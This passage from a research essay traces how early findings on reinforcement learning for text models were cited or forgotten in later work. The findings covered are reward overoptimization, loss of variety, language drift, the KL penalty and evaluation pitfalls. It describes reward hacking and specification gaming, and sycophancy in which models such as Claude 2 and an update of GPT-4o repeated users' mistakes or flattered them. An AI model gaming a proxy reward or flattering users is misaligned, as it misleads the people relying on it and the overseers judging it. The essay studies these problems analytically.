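Reward exploitation is the finding that was most clearly passed on. Ziegler and colleagues referred to "a long literature" on RL for language and listed experiments with BLEU, ROUGE and musical rules as rewards. They ended by quoting Paulus and colleagues, who had concluded from a failed summarizer that training on a single metric such as ROUGE can harm quality, and used this to argue for learning rewards from people, as RLHF does. Stiennon, who co-authored the Ziegler paper, led the next one, which cites Paulus for the same effect. Gao and colleagues in turn cite Stiennon.

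Gao and colleagues wrote that overoptimization had been "frequently observed, but not carefully measured", and did not claim to have discovered it. The later experiments were also worth running, because a learned reward might not have had the fault known from ROUGE, and nobody could tell without testing it.

The Salesforce summarizer was the first clear demonstration of overoptimization in text, but it is much less well known than the effect itself. Gao and colleagues trace overoptimization to economics and to reward hacking in games and simulated evolution, so their readers can find the Salesforce experiment only through Stiennon's paper. Aouad and colleagues, writing in 2026, trace the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and to safety research from 2017, and name Gao's paper as their closest experimental forerunner.

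### Pleasing users and the problem of testing

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) does not cite the 2019 work on cheerful chatbots or any other early work on RL for text. It credits a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra with raising the concern about sycophancy, and Perez and colleagues with demonstrating it in 2022. This would be a strong case of forgetting if sycophancy and the chatbots' cheerfulness had the same mechanism.

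Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy throughout the RL training of Anthropic's Claude 2. Some was present at the start, so pretraining or imitation must have contributed. During RL, the model became more likely to give feedback that suited the user's stated opinion and to repeat a user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Optimizing for the same reward could therefore increase or reduce this kind of sycophancy, depending on the model and the method of optimization.

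Later evidence also weakens the idea that human comparisons simply teach flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of these comparisons. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The chatbots of 2019 had a much more direct incentive to flatter because their reward came from users' moods. The GPT-4o update, which used a reward from thumbs-up buttons, resembles them more closely than most RLHF models do.

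The early lesson about evaluation passes the fourth test more easily. Jaques and colleagues had found that people can respond warmly to a bot and still rate the conversation poorly. OpenAI published a similar warning in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose judgments had trained it. A good result would show that the model had learned to satisfy those judgments, but the judgments might not capture what the researchers cared about. Six years later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, after users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial users were not the paid raters of 2019, so the match is imperfect. Still, OpenAI had to relearn a principle it had already published.

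### Variety and the survival of its measures

Loss of variety comes closest to independent rediscovery. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody had rigorously analysed how the different parts of RLHF affect variety. The claim was fair, since the translation and dialogue experiments had used other rewards. They mention two papers from 2021 and 2022 that had measured a decline, and speculation in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus. They do not cite Choshen and colleagues, or Caccia and colleagues' comparison of quality and variety in text generators.

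They do cite the melody generator, but for the KL penalty. They also use the distinct-n metric, which they credit to a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues on dull chatbot replies. The early researchers' metric thus survived better than the results they got with such metrics.

Kirk and colleagues ask why RLHF reduces variety so much, and suggest looking for remedies in research that trains RL agents to behave in varied ways, much of it on robots and simulated control. Choshen and colleagues had published a partial answer four years earlier, when they showed that RL can sharpen a distribution even with a constant reward. Kirk's training used a baseline and a KL penalty, which Choshen's simplest experiments lacked, so the earlier result would not have settled the question. It would still have supplied a hypothesis and a useful control experiment.

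The problem's name also changed, from "peakiness" to "mode collapse", a term that originally described image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern Branwen's website, applies the term to language models after RLHF. Its examples include models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry. Someone who searches for "mode collapse" will not easily find a translation paper about peakiness.

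In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* called it "a well-known anecdotal observation" that instruction-tuned models are less varied, although three groups had measured such losses in smaller text generators between 2018 and 2020. The 2024 experiments added to that work by separating the effect of imitation training from that of reward training. The two stages affected different kinds of variety, so RL cannot fully explain the loss of variety in modern chatbots.

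After RLHF researchers measured the loss of diversity, later papers continued to cite the finding. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which studies reasoning models, cites Kirk's paper. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) cites both Kirk and the 2016 paper on dull replies. The finding was mainly lost between the early work on text generators and RLHF, and some later researchers have begun to cite both.

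### A control experiment that was slow to spread

The random-reward experiments of 2025 fail three of the four tests. Shao and colleagues cite Choshen as earlier evidence that RL brings out existing abilities, so they do not present the idea as new. The mechanism also differs, because Choshen's result depended on a missing baseline. Finally, Shao and colleagues could hardly have predicted their result from Choshen's.

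The experimental design carried over, although the mechanism did not. Choshen compared a real reward with an uninformative one in 2019, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer did so again in 2021. If this comparison had become routine, researchers might have noticed sooner how easily some Qwen models improve. Shao and colleagues knew of the earlier work, but they still had to recommend the comparison in 2025 because it had not become standard practice.

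### Drift and the papers that joined two fields

Sullivan and Koller take the term language drift from Lazaridou and colleagues and present their experiments as extending such work to reasoning models. They also cite Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), whose agents started without any language and invented a code with some of the structure of language. Their list of earlier work does not include the Facebook negotiators, the translation game or seeded iterated learning.

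The last two omissions matter to their argument. By their third theorem, any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. They suggest this may explain why DeepSeek-R1 performed worse when its developers rewarded it for keeping to one language. But in Lee and colleagues' translation game, rewards that kept the English closer to normal also improved the German, as did seeded iterated learning.

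These results do not refute the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy. Training usually stops far short of that policy, and keeping to human language may help it get closer. The translation agents were small, and they wrote messages to a partner, which a chain of thought is not. Still, the experiments are relevant to whether legible reasoning must reduce performance, because the agents performed better when their language was legible.

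Other researchers had already connected the two fields. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) treated reward hacking, language drift and the "alignment tax" (the loss of other skills during alignment training) as names for one phenomenon. Combining them goes too far if the terms are meant to distinguish a model that gets high scores for bad output from one that develops a private code, but it let the researchers test one remedy on both old and new problems.

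Their method keeps a running average of the policy's parameters during RL. At intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, resets the average to the pretrained model, and continues training. Each reset undoes some of the drift, but the average preserves enough of what the policy has learned for it to recover quickly. They tried the method first on the translation game, then on a task that rewarded positive film reviews, and finally on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that answered technical questions. The method balanced reward and drift better than the methods they compared it with.

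Florian Strub and Aaron Courville, two of the Elastic Reset paper's four authors, had also worked on seeded iterated learning and brought the old test with them. This shows that researchers can pass on knowledge through their own later work as well as through citations. Sullivan and Koller do not cite the Elastic Reset paper either, so even a paper that connects two fields may not reach the next group that needs it.

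### How the KL penalty lost some of its reasons

The KL penalty spread further than any other early result, and researchers did not entirely forget its origin. Kirk and colleagues still credited the melody generator in 2023, but Gao and colleagues studied the penalty in 2022 without citing Jaques or Ziegler for it. The method had become a standard setting, and the missing citations are an example of what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so widely used that people stop citing its source.

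Later researchers credited the source of the penalty more consistently than they repeated the reasons for it. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons: keeping the output varied, the reward model reliable and the text coherent. The InstructGPT paper mentioned only the reward model's reliability. When Kirk and colleagues defined their reward, they said only that the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, without explaining why that is desirable.

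This matters when developers decide whether to remove the KL penalty. *DAPO* left it out, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. That argument does not address the penalty's effect on variety. Liu, Diao and colleagues found in 2025 that even a tiny penalty slowed entropy collapse, as Ziegler's first reason for the penalty would suggest. Ziegler had not measured this effect, so the later experiment added new evidence. Some developers may have known all three of Ziegler's reasons and still judged that the penalty did more harm than good.

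### Was anything really lost?

Those who think the field lost its early findings can point to missing citations. Gao, Kirk, Sharma, and Sullivan and Koller wrote influential or recent papers on four of these problems, and none of the four cites Ranzato, Paulus, Choshen, Lewis or Lee. A field can lose a finding that some of its members remember if it does not reach the people who need it. The control experiment with uninformative rewards and the translation results on drift would both have been useful to later researchers. On this view, the field spent years treating measurable effects as anecdotes because it had lost its early findings.

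The opposing view is that nothing important was lost, because the people who built RLHF knew the early work. OpenAI's first paper on language models and human preferences cited that work at length, used its main safeguard and quoted its main warning. In the 2023 Talk RL interview, the host noted that key OpenAI papers cite Jaques, and Jaques said that RLHF still used the KL method her group had applied to melodies and molecules. She said the reward model came from a separate line of work at OpenAI. Lessons evidently also passed between the company's own projects, since she described how its second summarization project improved on the first by working more closely with its raters, including in a shared chat group.

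This is convincing for reward exploitation and the KL penalty, but it offers little evidence about variety or drift. On Talk RL, Jaques wondered whether her chatbots' loss of variety had the same cause as the decline of OpenAI's models under long training. Few people were better placed to know, yet she offered it as a guess. She would have had little reason to wonder if the connection had been common knowledge among those who built RLHF.

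A more radical objection is that there was little to forget, because the early models failed for reasons that no longer apply. The chatbots learned from a small set of logs with an algorithm prone to inflated estimates. The translation system that improved under a constant reward lacked a baseline. The negotiating agents drifted because both were changing at once. An engineer in 2022 could reasonably have expected larger models, better algorithms and learned rewards to remove these faults, and they did remove some. Few modern chatbots write fragments like those in the Button summary. On this view, the resemblance between old and new reports is the kind Merton warned about.

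The objection is strongest for random rewards and for sycophancy about facts, and weakest where the problem comes from the objective rather than the model. Expected reward contains no term for variety, whatever the size of the network, and a reward that omits some part of quality will omit it for a capable model too. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy overoptimized about as much as a smaller one. Better reward models did help, which suggests that the early researchers were right about the source of the problem.

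One way to test whether two failures share a cause is to try the early remedy on the later system. The Elastic Reset experiments were close to such a test, and the same method worked on both the 2019 translation game and a modern chatbot. This is some evidence of a common cause, but it is not decisive, because moving a model partway back to its starting point would undo many kinds of damage. A remedy that targets one mechanism would be a better test. For example, if adding the missing baseline restored variety in the old translation system but not in a modern system that also lacked a baseline, the two would have lost variety for different reasons.

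## Why earlier findings dropped out of view

Later researchers may have overlooked early work for at least six reasons. The problems changed names, many warnings appeared in papers on other topics, and the research took place in separate communities. Researchers may also prefer recent papers, distrust results from small models, or lose knowledge when work moves into companies and people leave. Several of these reasons can be true at once, but they would lead to different patterns of loss. If researchers ignored papers because they were old, for example, useful methods should have disappeared as often as warnings.

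The table lists eleven cases where a later paper could have cited an early one. A shared term means both papers use the same name for the problem or method.

| Later paper | Early paper | Years between them | Shared term | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | Paulus and colleagues, on ROUGE | 5 | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | Choshen and colleagues, on peakiness | 4 | No | No |
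| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | Caccia and colleagues, on quality and diversity | 5 | Yes | No |
| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | Jaques and colleagues, on the KL penalty | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | Jiwei Li and colleagues, on distinct-n | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues (2023) | Jaques and colleagues, on cheerful chatbots | 4 | No | No |
| Shao and colleagues (2025) | Choshen and colleagues, on constant rewards | 6 | No | Yes |
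| Sullivan and Koller (2026) | Lewis and colleagues, on negotiating agents | 9 | No | No |
| Sullivan and Koller (2026) | Lee and colleagues, on the translation game | 7 | Yes | No |
| Sullivan and Koller (2026) | Lu and colleagues, on seeded iterated learning | 6 | Yes | No |
| Sullivan and Koller (2026) | Lazaridou and colleagues, on kinds of drift | 6 | Yes | Yes |

These are not a random sample, so they can count against a strong claim but cannot measure how large an effect is.

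### Different names for the same fault

People often find old work by searching for keywords, so someone who searches for "reward hacking" will not easily find papers that describe a summarizer with poor "readability" or a translation system with "peakiness".

Safety researchers meanwhile collected examples under their own term, "specification gaming". In 2018, Victoria Krakovna compiled *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list of systems that satisfy a stated objective without doing what the designer intended. Krakovna limited the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A chatbot that asks a question in every turn to collect points would qualify. A chatbot that becomes too cheerful, or a translation system that becomes too confident in its word choices, might count as merely suboptimal. DeepMind (2020) reported around 60 collected examples.

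The term "reward hacking" now covers more than it once did. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, applies it to unwanted strategies that score well on any proxy, including user ratings, benchmarks and unit tests. Many of the early faults would fit this description, but the early papers use older terms for them.

If differences in terminology were the main obstacle, later researchers should have found the early papers that shared their terms. They did cite more of these, three of the six in the table compared with one of the five others, but there are clear exceptions. Sullivan and Koller use the term "language drift" but cite neither Lee's nor Lu's paper, although both have it in their titles. OpenAI's researchers knew of the Salesforce summarizer in 2019 even though its developers had used a different term, readability.

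Names can also change because earlier work has been forgotten. If Kirk and colleagues had known the translation paper, they could have adopted the word "peakiness" or explained why they preferred another. How much the names mattered is conjecture, because authors rarely record what they searched for.

### Warnings inside papers about something else

Researchers usually publish a paper because something worked, so a fault may get only a table row or a sentence. The unreadable summaries appeared in one row of a table in a paper that presented a better summarizer. Google's doubts about RL took up a small part of a long description of a translation system. In the 2019 chatbot paper, the comparison showing that RL had not improved the quality ratings was in a footnote.

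If this explanation were right, papers devoted to a fault should have been remembered better than papers that mentioned one in passing, but the best-documented cases show the opposite. Choshen and colleagues put "weaknesses" in their title, and Lee and Lu both referred to countering drift in theirs, but the later papers to which these three were most relevant did not cite them. Ziegler did pick up the readability scores that Paulus had mentioned in passing, and Stiennon then picked them up from Ziegler.

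One possible reason, also conjecture, is that a successful method attracts readers, who then see the warning too. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train text generators with rewards, so they had a practical reason to read about a summarizer trained that way. A paper that mainly reports disappointing results from a method gives people less reason to use it, and those who give it up may stop reading about it.

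These cases are weak evidence of what usually happened to early warnings. A warning that nobody noticed leaves no trace in later work, so the visible examples are mostly the ones somebody found. What happened to the chatbot footnote may be more typical than what happened to the readability scores. A fair test would be to take a random sample of early papers, list every fault they report, and count how often later papers mention each one.

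### Separate research communities

Work on language processing, agent communication, music generation and AI safety had partly different readers, so a finding could be familiar to one group and unknown to another. Citations give a rough measure of such divisions. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced about 3.1 million citations from some 77,000 papers on language processing. The share that went to other papers in the field was 5 percent in 1980, 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020.

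They also measured how widely a field spreads its citations, with the index

1 − Σ p_f²

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. This is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If 80 percent go to one field and 20 percent to another, the index is 0.32. For language processing it fell by about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for 23 fields rose by 0.08.

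Natural language processing was turning away from linguistics but not from machine learning. Computer science received 81.8 percent of the field's citations, and machine learning received about as many as all the fields outside computer science combined. The share of citations that stayed within natural language processing grew, but by 2022 it had only reached the average for other fields. Wahle and colleagues did not treat AI safety as a separate field, so their figures cannot show whether safety researchers read papers on language processing.

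Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared safety researchers with people working on AI ethics. They examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined authors in the same group. Five percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the two groups. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links within a group rose to 89.7 percent. A few people can therefore provide much of the connection between two communities, though the division between safety and language processing may be wider or narrower than this one.

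The history of RLHF gives a more specific reason to expect gaps. Lambert and colleagues explain that RLHF's optimization methods come from control theory, where goals such as using the least energy have a clear measure. They warn that assumptions from older technologies can return as "blind spots", including the assumption that a higher reward means better behaviour. Anyone who had read the Button summary would have doubted this assumption, but researchers who had worked only on control problems had less reason to doubt it.

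Their own account has a similar gap. They trace the measurement of human preferences back to a French book on logic from 1662, but start the history of RLHF for language models with a 2018 paper on learned reward models. They also observe that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, an older field concerned with inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. They attribute this mainly to the engineering route developers took to a stable version of RLHF.

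Separation between research communities does not explain every case well. If it were the main barrier, findings should move between communities when researchers do, as happened with Elastic Reset. But Choshen's and Kirk's papers appeared at the same machine-learning conference, ICLR, four years apart, and Sullivan and Koller had already reached the agent-communication literature when they cited Lazaridou and colleagues. Separation can explain why a reference list omits a whole literature, but not why it includes one paper and omits the most closely related ones.

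### A preference for recent papers

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied 71,568 papers on language processing. About 62 percent of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and about 17 percent were more than ten years old. Citations to a typical paper peaked one year after it appeared, then halved roughly every four years. The share of references more than ten years old reached about 30 percent in 2014 and fell to about 17.5 percent by 2021.

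The fall in that share exaggerates the change in reading habits. Reference lists grew by 42 percent over the same period, so the number of old works in an average list fell by only about a sixth. Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as a tendency to cite too little relevant good work from the past. They say that nobody can measure it directly, because it takes an expert to judge which old papers are relevant.

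Other researchers dispute whether the trend reflects a bias. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined about 300,000 preprints in 15 subfields. In AI, the average age of references fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. In language processing it fell from 10.9 to 6.15 years, and in one branch of mathematics it rose from 14.9 to 17.2. Nguyen and Eger attribute the difference to how quickly AI researchers produce new work. Submissions to the main language-processing conferences rose from 664 to 3,378 over the same years.

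Growth in the number of papers can lower the average age of references even if authors don't prefer new papers. Suppose the number of papers grows exponentially at a rate g, and authors pick references at random from everything published so far. The average reference is then 1/g years old. Submissions grew at a rate of about 0.18 a year, which gives an average of 5.5 years. The true figure without any preference for new papers would be somewhat higher, since the field grew more slowly before 2013, but growth could clearly account for much of the fall.

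Wahle, Ruas and colleagues disagreed in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). They compared 20 fields over 43 years and found that citations to papers more than ten years old had fallen from their peak by 12.8 percent in language processing and 5.5 percent in machine learning. Linguistics and mathematics fell less, by 4.6 and 2.8 percent, which suggests a wider change in science. To test the effect of growth, they divided the average age of citations by log(V + 1), where V is the number of papers in a year. Language processing still fell by 10.4 percent on this measure.

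This adjustment does not resolve the objection, because the divisor grows with V and the measure therefore falls even if citation ages stay the same. The increase in conference submissions from 664 to 3,378 would alone lower it by 20 percent. The falls in slower-growing fields are better evidence, although they conflict with the rise that Nguyen and Eger found in mathematics.

In these eleven cases, age doesn't predict which early RL papers dropped out of view. The papers that later authors cited were 6.3 years old on average, and those they left out were 5.7. Kirk's reference list is the clearest evidence, because the same authors chose all of it. They cited papers from 2016 and 2017 for a metric and a penalty, but left out papers from 2018 and 2019 on the loss of variety they were studying. A preference for recent work would have favored the later papers.

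A preference for recent work should erase successes as readily as warnings, but BLEU, ROUGE, REINFORCE and the KL penalty all remained in use. These tools plausibly stayed current because every new paper that uses them cites them again, which does not happen with warnings. If so, the warnings were lost because they were not used, and their age only affected when the loss became visible.

### The switch to large models

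Translation researchers had changed methods in a similar way a few years earlier. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how statistical translation, which relied on large tables of phrases, dominated for more than a decade. Neural systems then began winning the annual competitions within two years, and Google switched to one in 2016. Research on the old method "quickly faded".

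The same history gave researchers reason to distrust results from small systems. Many had improved statistical translation in small tests by adding grammar or meaning, and Google tried the promising ideas at full scale. None led to a lasting invention, and Google's statistical system remained a phrase table to the end. Researchers who remembered this could reasonably expect a fault in a small recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, to reveal little about a large transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

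But lessons about rewards and evaluation lasted better than lessons about grammar. In 2003, translation researchers were already training statistical systems directly on BLEU, twelve years before Ranzato and colleagues did so with neural networks. By 2005, others had noticed that BLEU might favour phrase-based systems because it counts matching phrases. Saphra and colleagues also write that the field "is rediscovering" a problem with human judgments. People asked for a single rating without clear guidance tend to reward fluency over accuracy. Translation researchers had worried about fluent but unfaithful output years before RLHF. Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the essay with Saphra, had also co-written the translation-game paper on language drift.

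There is direct evidence that people doubted early versions of RLHF. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on a recurrent language model, but the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up". There is less evidence that doubt about RL for text was widespread around 2020. Choshen and colleagues argued that RL did little for translation, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer soon disputed this.

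The switch from recurrent networks to transformers probably did not cause the earlier warnings to drop out of view. The losses did not begin with the first large transformers, and they did not extend to methods. Ziegler and colleagues used a transformer in 2019 and still took both warnings and the KL penalty from work on recurrent networks.

The citations disappeared once researchers had observed similar effects in newer models. Newer work had taken the place of the early results, so Gao, Kirk and Sharma may never have considered and rejected them. This would also explain why Shao and colleagues went back to Choshen, whose experiment with a constant reward had no well-known counterpart in large models. It does not explain why the translation game is missing from recent work on drift, and no author has confirmed choosing references this way.

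If researchers had left out old results because they judged that the results no longer applied, rather than because they had forgotten them, one would expect some later papers to mention the results and say why they do not carry over. Gao, Kirk, Sharma, and Sullivan and Koller do not do this for the early papers they leave out. Lack of space may be one reason.

### Work that moved into companies

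Much of what a company learns stays in internal documents and conversations, and some of it leaves with its staff. By Christiano's account, the people behind RLHF changed quickly, and the research team had three leaders in about three years. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team on language models in 2018. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano led the team until the start of 2021, when Jan Leike replaced him. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put the research into products, and this group became a separate team.

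Staff turnover should erase unwritten knowledge but not what is in published papers. The InstructGPT paper gives fewer reasons for the KL penalty than the 2019 paper does. The missing reasons had not left with the previous team, though it may look that way, because Christiano co-wrote both papers. The later authors may have named only the reason that mattered most to them.

The GPT-4o update, which went against OpenAI's own 2019 warning about evaluation, is a more plausible case. By 2025, two leaders of the earlier work had left OpenAI years before. Whether their absence made a difference is conjecture, since the people who approved the update may have known about the warning and trusted their trial anyway.

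Broader measurements show only slight differences in citation habits between industry-funded papers and others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. For 2018 to 2022, the average reference was 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers and 5.03 in unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them, but publicly funded and unfunded papers each favoured their own group even more.

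These figures may miss the most relevant work, because Gnewuch and Ruas identified industry papers by the funding that authors acknowledged, and because companies such as OpenAI publish mostly outside these conferences. The industry-funded share of conference papers rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were turning to preprints and their own websites, where reports can appear without reviewers who might point out missing earlier work.

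The move into companies does not seem to be the main reason earlier findings were lost. The best-preserved finding, that optimizing a proxy can ruin a text, passed from one OpenAI paper to the next. University researchers contributed to the later work on language drift and were part of Kirk's team, which did not cite the early work on variety. Universities also lose people, since doctoral students usually leave within a few years. The missing link between early and later work on sycophancy fits the explanation better, because Sharma and colleagues' paper came from Anthropic. But Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so changes of staff had also brought knowledge into the company.
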